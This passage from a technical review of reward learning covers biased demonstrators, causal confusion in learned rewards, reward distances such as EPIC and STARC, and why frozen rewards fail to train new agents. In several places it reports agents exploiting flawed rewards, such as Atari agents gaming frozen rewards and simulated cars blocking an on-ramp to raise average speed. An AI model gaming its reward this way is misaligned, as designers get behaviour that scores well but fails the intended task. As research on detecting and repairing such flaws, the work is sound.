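The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, the five biased ones described earlier, and a noisy version of each of these six. The score is the percentage of the maximum intended reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward. The last column gives the scores when an exact planning calculation that assumes the demonstrator is optimal replaces the neural network.

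| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns bias, some rewards known | Network, learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
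| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the demonstrator's bias beat the Boltzmann assumption by an average of about 10 points when some rewards were known and about 7 when none were. The gains were largest for hyperbolic discounters whose choices were also noisy.

The last column is evidence that inheritance is not a general rule. The exact planner wrongly assumed that the biased demonstrators were optimal, yet it scored at least 96% for four of the five noiseless demonstrators and 87.5% for the fifth, which was myopic. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square, even by a poor route, reveals that square's location, so the agent can plan its own route there. A bias that affects only the route may therefore do little harm, while one that changes the destination,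 such as stopping at a small reward nearby, is more dangerous.

When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner beat both versions that learned the bias by about 10 points, because their more flexible neural network only approximates planning. That loss is as large as the average gain from learning the bias. Better networks might reduce it, but these 2019 results do not show by how much.

The starting assumption was essential. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the version with no known rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument would suggest. Yet it predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the version with that training, so designers who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the one with the almost useless reward. On new maps, the version without the initial training predicted 72% of an optimal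 demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with it.

### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also have the right rule for how people choose but be wrong about the options they are choosing from. The peanut shopper in an earlier section, for example, noticed only one of the two packets. Freedman and colleagues measured how much harm such mistakes do in four simulated grids where the robot had to infer how bad lava and each extra step are.

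The table compares the robot that was mistaken about the person's options with one that knew them. It gives the difference in return, where a negative number means the mistaken robot did better. The best option is the best one across the person's real set and the robot's assumed set combined.

| Does the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
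| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The typical mistake was harmless, with a median loss of 0 in every row. The average loss of 2.059 comes from a few very bad trials out of 24, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7.

These disasters are the reversals described earlier, in which the person's choice looks like the worst one available. Suppose the person can only take bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves the even worse path out of the options it thinks the person had, and adds several better ones, the person appears to have deliberately chosen the path that is longest and has the most lava. The robot then infers that the person likes long paths and lava.

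Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming the person had too many options rather than too few. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, and the person had at least two options of different value, their choice beats at least one alternative and so cannot look like the worst. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the average loss was still 0.228 when the person lacked the best option. The advice also does not help with the peanut shopper, who had only one option.

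The researchers also tested a more realistic misunderstanding, in which the person thought the word "goal" meant that the task had to end there. The person therefore never considered a path that avoided the lava and finished elsewhere, and gave a demonstration that crossed lava to reach the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected the safer path, and lost 0.666 as a result.

### Mistakes that carry information

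A demonstrator's errors can help the learner if the learner models them correctly. In the rug task, a flawless demonstrator would detour around the rug whether the penalty per rug cell was 1.5 or 3, so its detours can't distinguish the two. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 0.5 crosses the rug 38% of the time if the penalty is 1.5 and 12% of the time if it is 3, so the learner can use the frequency of crossings to infer the penalty.

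*Human irrationality* shows that systematic biases can be informative in the same way. In one example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes to drive fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed but not if she prefers to go slowly, so only her behaviour reveals the preference.

The paper tested this idea on 20 randomly generated tasks with 64 candidate rewards each. The learner knew exactly how each simulated demonstrator made decisions and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward. With 30 recorded steps, the learner did better than with a rational demonstrator for at least one strength of Boltzmann noise and of each of six types of bias. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The learner did best with a demonstrator who was too optimistic about outcomes, followed by one who thought outcomes were more random than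 they were.

These results are for the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. They also depend on the learner having the correct model of the person's bias. According to the paper, a learner that treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than if it had ignored the recordings and kept its initial beliefs. This happens with the habitual rug-crosser in the first section, where the learner starts undecided and becomes almost certain of the wrong reward.

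### Evidence from human players

Hong and colleagues tested their findings on recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander. They used behavioural cloning to train a single policy on the combined recordings, and this policy stood in for a human demonstrator. It tended to misjudge gravity and crash before it had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the centre. A learner that assumes skilled play could mistake the crash site for the target and infer that the pad is closer to the centre than it is. An agent trained on that reward would also land short, so it could plausibly inherit a real human error.

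The researchers then improved the learner's model in stages by mixing more and more of the human policy into the near-optimal one. As the mixture became more human, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, and no small model error caused a large reward error. They saw the same pattern in the reverse experiment, in which the learner assumed near-optimal play and the demonstrator gradually became more human.

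This result supports the simulated finding that better models of people lead to better rewards, but the test is narrow. It used one game with one unknown number, and every improvement moved the model directly towards the policy that supplied the demonstrations. Designers do not have that policy to guide them, so they could choose a plausible but wrong type of bias, and the experiment does not show what would happen if they did.

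The other experiments in this section used only simulated demonstrators. The link between model error and reward error is therefore better supported than the gains from learning a bias, the losses from wrong assumptions about people's options, or the benefits of informative mistakes.

Applying these methods to people would also require knowing what some of them wanted. Designers can't tell whether players misjudge gravity or prefer to land near the centre unless they know, for at least some recordings, where the player was trying to land.

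## Rewards that depend on the wrong features

A learned reward can be wrong even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose designers recorded a driver's commute while roadworks closed the short road, so he correctly took the long road every time. A reward fitted to those trips may favour the long road itself instead of an early arrival, in which case a car that follows this reward will still take the long road after the short one reopens.

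*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has a low error on held-out data but a policy that optimises it does badly under the true reward. The usual cause is causal confusion, in which the learner predicts the training data from a feature that accompanies success without causing it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever a driver brakes. The learned reward may favour braking when the light is on, although the light doesn't cause the braking.

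### Narrow data and bad habits

Narrow data is enough to cause misidentification, even if the demonstrator makes none of the errors that lead to inherited bias. A driver who wrongly believes the short road is closed will keep taking the long one, so new recordings would repeat the error. The driver in the roadworks example would switch as soon as the short road reopened, so recordings made after that would correct the reward. More recordings from the original weeks would not help in either case.

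The two problems can combine. Suppose a driver habitually takes the long road when he leaves early, and takes the short road, which is ten minutes quicker, only when he leaves late. In 100 recorded trips, he leaves early 80 times and arrives on time, and leaves late 20 times and arrives late. A judge who correctly ranks every punctual trip above every late one produces 1,600 comparisons, and the long-road trip ranks higher in all of them. The ranking contains no errors, but it favors the long road because the driver takes that road only when he leaves early enough to arrive on time. Recording a few trips where he leaves early and takes the short road would break this pattern.

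### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues studied misidentification in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In another task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in a third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an agent on the true reward, mixed different amounts of random action into its behaviour, and compared every possible pair among 324 of the resulting trajectories. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 comparisons, so the labels had no errors. They then froze the reward learned from these comparisons and trained a policy on it.

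| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the failing policies received an average total of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful ones. The failing arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward states in the data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for it, and the arm could collect a very large amount of that bonus by spinning.

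The feeding task is the clearest example of a learned reward with high accuracy producing a bad policy. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Let x be its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A correct reward would be −|x|, but the learned one behaved more like −x. Both rank positions in front of the mouth in the same order. At 20 cm behind the mouth, however, −|x| is −20 and −x is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. If 3% of the held-out comparisons involve positions behind the mouth and the learned reward gets only those wrong, its accuracy is 97%. But the policy is trained to maximize the learned reward, so it moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

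On HalfCheetah, however, the learned reward was roughly right when trained on at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, as its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Extra features, noisy labels and hidden variables

Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs and the labels. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The policy got worse as the researchers left in more of these distractors, and it improved greatly when they removed them all. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its learned reward misused a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

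Two imperfect judges produced rewards that were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as those from an error-free judge, but led to much worse policies. One judge followed the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The other gave no wrong answers but skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, so missing comparisons between bad behaviours were enough to make the policy much worse.

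The researchers also measured how far each feeding reward was from the true one, using a distance that is unaffected by shaping and rescaling. The noisy judge's reward was closer to the true reward than the error-free judge's on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states that policies visited later (0.164 against 0.130). Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone.

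Hidden variables had the largest effect. In a separate feeding test, a reward model that could observe everything relevant led to 97.3% success. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

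Two possible remedies failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the policy could exploit errors in the penalty too. Tien and colleagues also tried 50 rounds of refinement, each adding correct comparisons of ten new trajectories from the latest policy. The policies still performed poorly, although test error stayed low. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, but it shows that correct feedback on the agent's own behaviour is not always enough.

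### Looking inside a learned reward

Held-out accuracy cannot show which features a reward uses, so Michaud and colleagues inspected the reward networks directly. They measured how much the output changed when they altered each part of the image, then tested their explanations on images they made by hand. They had trained the networks to predict the true reward on an expert's recordings, which should be easier than learning a reward from human judgements.

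In one grid world, the agent earns 1 for covering a goal square that appears in one of two corners. The learned reward returned 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was. These values are correct in ordinary play because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the learned reward was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal.

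They then put goals in both corners. The learned reward now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and a slightly negative value elsewhere, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Covering a goal still left fewer goals visible, so it remained the best action. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

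In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. Brown and colleagues had prevented this in T-REX by hiding the score. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score after fitting the reward, the learned reward's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that reward still earned 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746, respectively. Inspecting a learned reward can therefore reveal a wrong rule, but not whether that rule will produce a bad policy.

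### Choosing comparisons that break the pattern

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks, each with a misleading clue. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Recordings of an agent that walks to the goal and stops make still water look like the objective. In the others, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training but not during testing. At most 10% of the recordings had low returns, to imitate real settings where failures are damaging.

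Their remedy, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), spends a limited number of comparisons in three steps.

1. The reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights. A program uses this to pick the stored recording whose rank would reduce the model's uncertainty most.
2. A judge compares that recording with a few others in a ranked list until its place is clear. Equally good recordings share a place.
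3. The program infers how the recording compares with everything else in the list.

Placing another recording among 30 ranked ones takes about five questions and yields 30 labelled pairs. However, a wrong answer can produce many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a weakness, and they kept it low in their tests. IMPEC needs no new behaviour from the agent, but it needs a judge who can answer questions while the reward is being learned.

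The table gives average true returns over five runs. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if IMPEC were no better than ordinary preference learning.

| Task | Misleading clue | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
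| Lava, goal moves | Position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Position | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Most of the gain came from avoiding complete failures. In a further test with 25 runs of each method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with ordinary learning, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary learning needed ten times as many labelled pairs to produce results as consistent as IMPEC's. The evidence for the remedy is so far suggestive but weak, especially for the colour and door tasks.

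### More varied data and larger models

Extra data helped in Chen and colleagues' tasks because some recordings did not follow the misleading pattern. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a harder case in which every comparison within a task follows the pattern. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the larger cube.

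| Training from images | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| All four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four, with stated reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Variety helped but did not solve the problem. Training on Pick and Push together left the Pick score at 16.7%, even though the larger cube is a different colour in each task. The reward model also takes a description of the task as input, so it can learn a separate colour rule for each task.

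The highest scores came from ReCouPLe, which also uses a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the model's summary of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the version shown in the table, training also makes the remainder score both trajectories equally.

Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped much less. In a two-task version without images, raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the Pick score from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, so the tests do not measure how well the method works when people give vague or mistaken reasons.

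There is less evidence about larger pre-trained models. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a pre-trained language encoder in all their reward models to read a description that mentioned the larger cube, but the models trained without reasons still relied on colour. The image encoder learned from the task data, so the experiment did not test pre-trained vision. Tien and colleagues tested a larger network without pre-training. Its reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the training data (a distance of 0.210 instead of 0.233), but further from it on the states the policy visited (0.707 instead of 0.598).

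Reward models for text, usually built on pre-trained language models, can make the same kind of error. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), models learned to pick the odd one out from lists of five foods, four of one type and one of another. A model trained only on lists with four fruits can succeed by picking whatever is not fruit. On other types of food, such models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. A different training method that also used unlabelled examples of the new types largely fixed this, which again suggests that the variety of the data matters.

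Robometer combines a large pre-trained model with more than a million varied trajectories, and it ordered new robot recordings better than earlier models did. However, Liang and colleagues did not swap misleading features in the tests described earlier, so their results do not show how much pre-training protects against this error.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

Tien, Chen and Hwang, Korkmaz and their colleagues all used preference labels, and Michaud and colleagues used the true reward. None of them tested a reward learned from human demonstrations. How far their findings apply to such rewards depends partly on how the learner uses the demonstrations.

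A likelihood method compares the recorded action with others available in the same situation. If the walls are blue whatever the demonstrator does, a bonus for blue walls adds the same amount to every option and cancels out. A contrast method can still learn to reward blue walls, because a classifier can use them to tell the demonstrations from recordings made elsewhere.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using 100 human demonstrations per task. An agent trained on a classifier's output learned to lift a block, but failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. Changing the colour of the demonstrator's gripper also hurt performance. In their method the classifier keeps learning, and the problem gets worse as the agent improves, because irrelevant details become the only way to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator.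 A frozen classifier doesn't get worse in this way, but it can still rely on irrelevant details it has already learned.

Likelihood methods can still confuse features that the demonstrator does affect. A path that curves around a laptop may also pass close to a person, and the recording does not show which mattered. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark the parts of the state relevant to each demonstrator's instruction. Training then penalised the reward for changing when random noise altered the other parts. With 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm, the average loss from choosing a trajectory with the learned reward was 44.8% lower than when the instruction was used only as an input. This method would not correct the feeding robot's error, since the spoon's position is relevant.

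Human corrections have a similar limit. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), no model could learn that the laptop was the relevant feature from corrections to a robot's movement. Instead, they all gave high values to the area where the laptop and a cup had started. Moving the laptop would separate the object from its location, and the paper tests such changes to the scene as another form of feedback.

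In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) argue that pooling data from experts with different preferences under one label lets those preferences enter the learned reward as if they were part of the task. They instead keep each expert's data separate and use the differences between experts to favour features that predict behaviour equally well for all of them. This can filter out a habit specific to one expert, but not one that all the experts share.

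## Whether a learned reward can train a new policy

Designers can correct a flawed reward only if their tests reveal the flaw. Researchers use four methods to check whether a learned reward is faithful to the intended one.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | How well the reward predicts labels that its training data did not include |
| Reward distance | How differently the learned and intended rewards score the same behaviour |
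| First-agent performance | How well the policy trained alongside the reward does under the intended reward |
| Relearning | How well a new policy, trained from scratch on the frozen reward, does under the intended reward |

### Good results from bad rewards

Held-out accuracy measures a reward only on the behaviour in the data, so the feeding robot's reward could pass this test and still produce a bad policy. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in general, a policy that optimises a reward visits states outside the test set, and the reward may be wrong there.

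Similarly, if an agent trains while the reward is still changing, its good performance doesn't show that the final reward can train a new agent. It may have learned behaviour from the series of rewards that the final reward alone could not produce in an untrained agent. When a reward is learned entirely offline, as in T-REX, no agent trains alongside it, so training the first policy on it is already a relearning test.

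Relearning comes closest to how designers would use a pre-trained reward, but its results can mislead. The new policy may do poorly because of the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the reward, or do well even though the reward ranks some outcomes wrongly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. A reward that ranks A first, C second and B last still leads the agent to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

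### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A reward distance compares two rewards without training a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work as a distance, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rank options the same way. For options A, B and C, rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are far apart but give the same ranking, while rewards of (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) are close together but give opposite rankings.

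Gleave and colleagues developed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which has two steps. The first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ · M(s′) − M(s) − γ · m

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and arriving at a random state, and m is the average of M over all states. Any shaping in R also changes these averages, by amounts that exactly cancel it. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of test transitions and converts it into a distance:

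distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the intended rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC therefore detects that the rewards for B and C are swapped, an error that relearning misses while A is reachable.

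Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm. The return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the intended one is at most

16 · K · (size of the intended reward) · (distance) / (1 − γ)

K describes how well the test data cover the transitions that the optimal policies make. For every transition and time step, K must be at least how often either optimal policy makes that transition at that step, divided by how often the test data contain it. If the test data leave out a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not apply.

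The bound is loose even with perfect coverage. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, so the size is 1, and let γ be 0.9 and K be 1. A distance of 0.1 then allows a loss of up to 16, although no policy can lose more than 20.

EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that never happen, because its averages pair states with random next states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such transitions, since they lie outside its training data.

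Skalse and colleagues propose STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that takes the environment's transition dynamics into account. Under a STARC distance, the two rewards in the earlier slippery-floor example count as equal on that floor but different on a dry one. The ranking-based distance that Skalse and Abate used to study misspecification belongs to this family. A STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some choice of policies would lead to a large loss.

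Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. The distance was harder to estimate in Reacher, the larger robot-arm task, where the estimate for the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90 instead of the correct 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negated true reward 1.71, so the rewards were still in the right order.

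Both distances require the intended reward, which designers usually lack outside simulations. Gleave and colleagues suggest that designers could instead compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. This would catch errors specific to one method but not a bias in the demonstrations, because methods that learn from the same biased drivers may all reward taking the long road.

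### Rewards that worked only for their first agent

Gleave and colleagues also trained new agents on learned rewards, in a simulated maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward from labelled rewards, one from preferences and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on random behaviour, and the agents' returns under the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

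| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | First agent | New agent | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labelled rewards | 0.04 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, scores states | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, scores states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The adversarial rewards look as good as the true reward when judged by how their first agents perform, but they are useless for training new agents. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable along the paths the first agent takes but not along those an untrained agent tries. The EPIC distance correctly indicated the problem in this case.

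The researchers then designed a "mirage" reward to make the distance measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, and an expert almost never does. The distance from the true reward was therefore small, at 0.017 measured on random behaviour and 0.00005 on the expert's, but a new agent trained on the mirage reward scored −30.4. The problem showed up only in test data that mixed expert and random behaviour, where the distance was 0.397, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the goal.

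### Demonstrations as comparison labels

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) turned demonstrations into training labels for a reward model. An expert game tester supplied three to nine recorded games for each of nine Atari titles. The method then has four steps.

1. The agent clones the tester's play.
2. The clone plays, and a program picks 500 pairs of clips from its games, each clip about 1.7 seconds long. A judge marks the better clip in each pair.
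3. The program pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 labels without any human effort.
4. The reward model learns from all the labels with the Bradley-Terry rule. The agent and the reward model then train in alternation while the judge labels another 6,300 pairs of the agent's clips.

In most experiments the judge was a program with access to the game's score. The automatic labels in step 3 are based on the assumption that the tester always plays better than the clone. These labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns anything. They lowered scores in Breakout, where the tester averaged only 38 points and never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

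Poor demonstrations can also harm the agent without affecting the reward. The agent kept imitating the tester throughout training. In Enduro, where the tester played relatively badly, this limited the agent's score, which improved when the researchers gradually removed the imitation. The same change lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent made no progress without demonstrations.

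When people replaced the program as judges, 5% to 10% of their labels were wrong. Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the program's labels to test the effect of such mistakes. Errors at those rates made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the human labels were consistently wrong. In Pong and Breakout, the judges gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain learned reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive. The reward model had learned the judges' biases as part of the goal, much as it can learn a demonstrator's bias.

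### New agents on frozen rewards

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent. The new agents had a finished reward from the start, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their game scores collapsed during training even as the learned reward they collected kept rising.

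These rewards had come from successful runs, and those learned from the program's labels mostly matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. In some games, an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong time. The first agents sometimes found loopholes too, but new labels on that behaviour closed them. Exploitation lasted only when the reward was frozen, as it would be if fitted entirely before training.

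McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes relearning fail. They used HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 comparisons of clips from a program that followed the Bradley-Terry rule. They kept that number fixed and varied how long the first agent trained while supplying the clips, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for 50 relearning runs.

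Longer training raised the first agent's true return but lowered the new agents' true return. Designers who judged the rewards by their first agents would therefore have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

The comparison data may explain this result. The first agent's clips ranged from poor to good running when it trained for 1 million steps, but nearly all showed good running when it trained for 8 million. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the second reward overfitted to good running because it was learned from little data on how a poor runner becomes a good one.

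A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the true reward is the robot's forward speed v, and every clip shows speeds between 8 and 10. A learned reward of |v − 5| ranks all these clips correctly because it also rises with speed in that range. It correctly rewards an agent already running at 9 for speeding up. But an untrained agent starts at 0, where the learned reward is 5, and speeding up to 2 reduces it to 3. Running backwards increases the learned reward, so the untrained agent learns to run backwards.

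Demonstration sets are often like this, because designers try to record people who do the task well. The HalfCheetah result is only indirect evidence about such sets, because its labels were simulated preferences. The maze result is more direct evidence, because the two rewards that failed there were learned from demonstrations.

However, McKinney and colleagues cite an inverse reinforcement learning method by Ni and colleagues whose rewards trained new agents to the expert's level. In McKinney and colleagues' own 10-by-10 grid, training the first agent for longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance, but did not noticeably harm the new agents.

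### Choosing the best of a thousand policies

Optimising a learned reward makes its errors matter more, because it selects policies partly for how much the reward overestimates them. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The learned reward scores each policy at its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

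The best candidate has an expected true value of 3.2. The learned scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages about √2 · 3.24 = 4.6. True value and error have equal variance, so on average half of a high score is error. The candidate with the highest learned score therefore has an expected true value of 2.3.

This is worse than the best candidate but much better than a random one, which has an expected value of 0. Searching a million candidates raises the expected true value of the chosen one to 3.4. Random errors of this kind make the designer too optimistic about the chosen policy, but they don't make the search counterproductive.

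One additional candidate visits a state missing from the data. Its true value is −5, but the learned reward happens to score it 10. The search examines a random subset of the 1,001 candidates and picks the one in that subset with the highest learned score.

| Candidates examined | Chance of finding the flawed one | Expected true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
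| 500 | 50% | −1.4 |
| 1,001 | 100% | −5.0 |

The flawed policy's score of 10 is higher than almost every ordinary candidate's, so the search picks that policy whenever it finds it. This makes a thorough search disastrous, although a little searching is safe. The flaw barely affects held-out accuracy, because the learned reward ranks 75% of random pairs of ordinary candidates correctly and the flawed policy appears in only 0.2% of all pairs.

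Reinforcement learning moves step by step towards higher learned reward rather than sampling policies at random. It may therefore reach a spurious peak sooner than this table suggests, or never reach it if lower scores surround the peak.

### Covering more states or avoiding unfamiliar ones

Wider coverage corrects a spurious score if the new data include the state in question and show that it is bad. For demonstrations, this means keeping mediocre and failed attempts, as in Robometer's training data. More labels on good behaviour may not help, because comparing two clips from the same expert provides little information about the states that experts avoid. Ibarz and colleagues asked the judge to compare pairs of clips from the demonstrations so that the reward model would cover more of each game, but performance did not change.

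Designers can also make the reward more conservative where data are missing, for example by averaging an ensemble of networks. Suppose five networks score an unfamiliar state 10, 1, −2, 0 and 1, and all score a familiar good state 4. An agent trained on the first network alone would seek out the unfamiliar state. An agent trained on the average would prefer the familiar state, because the unfamiliar one averages 2. A more conservative option is to use the lowest score, which is −2 for the unfamiliar state.

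McKinney and colleagues tested averaging reward networks in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents spent most of their time there, so the data included little from the outer room. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With an average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their results alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

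The researchers tested the ensemble only in this grid, not on HalfCheetah. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so it does not remove a bias in the data they share. Stronger pessimism can also penalize good policies, as Bayesian REX showed on Breakout, where a low bound made an unusually good policy look risky.

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to behaviour that designers already trust. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried this on four simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars on a highway, and watering tomatoes in a grid. Each task had a hand-written reward with a known flaw. The highway task, for instance, rewarded high average speed, and the cars learned to block the on-ramp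 so no other traffic could join.

The researchers penalised the policy for visiting different states from a reference policy. In three of the tasks, the reference policy was trained to imitate human demonstrations or past decisions. The penalty worked less well than repairing the reward, and they concluded that the reference policies were not good enough for it to work. Tien and colleagues found that a similar penalty made their policies worse. Keeping a policy close to the data also preserves any habits in the data.

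### Repairing a reward with new comparisons

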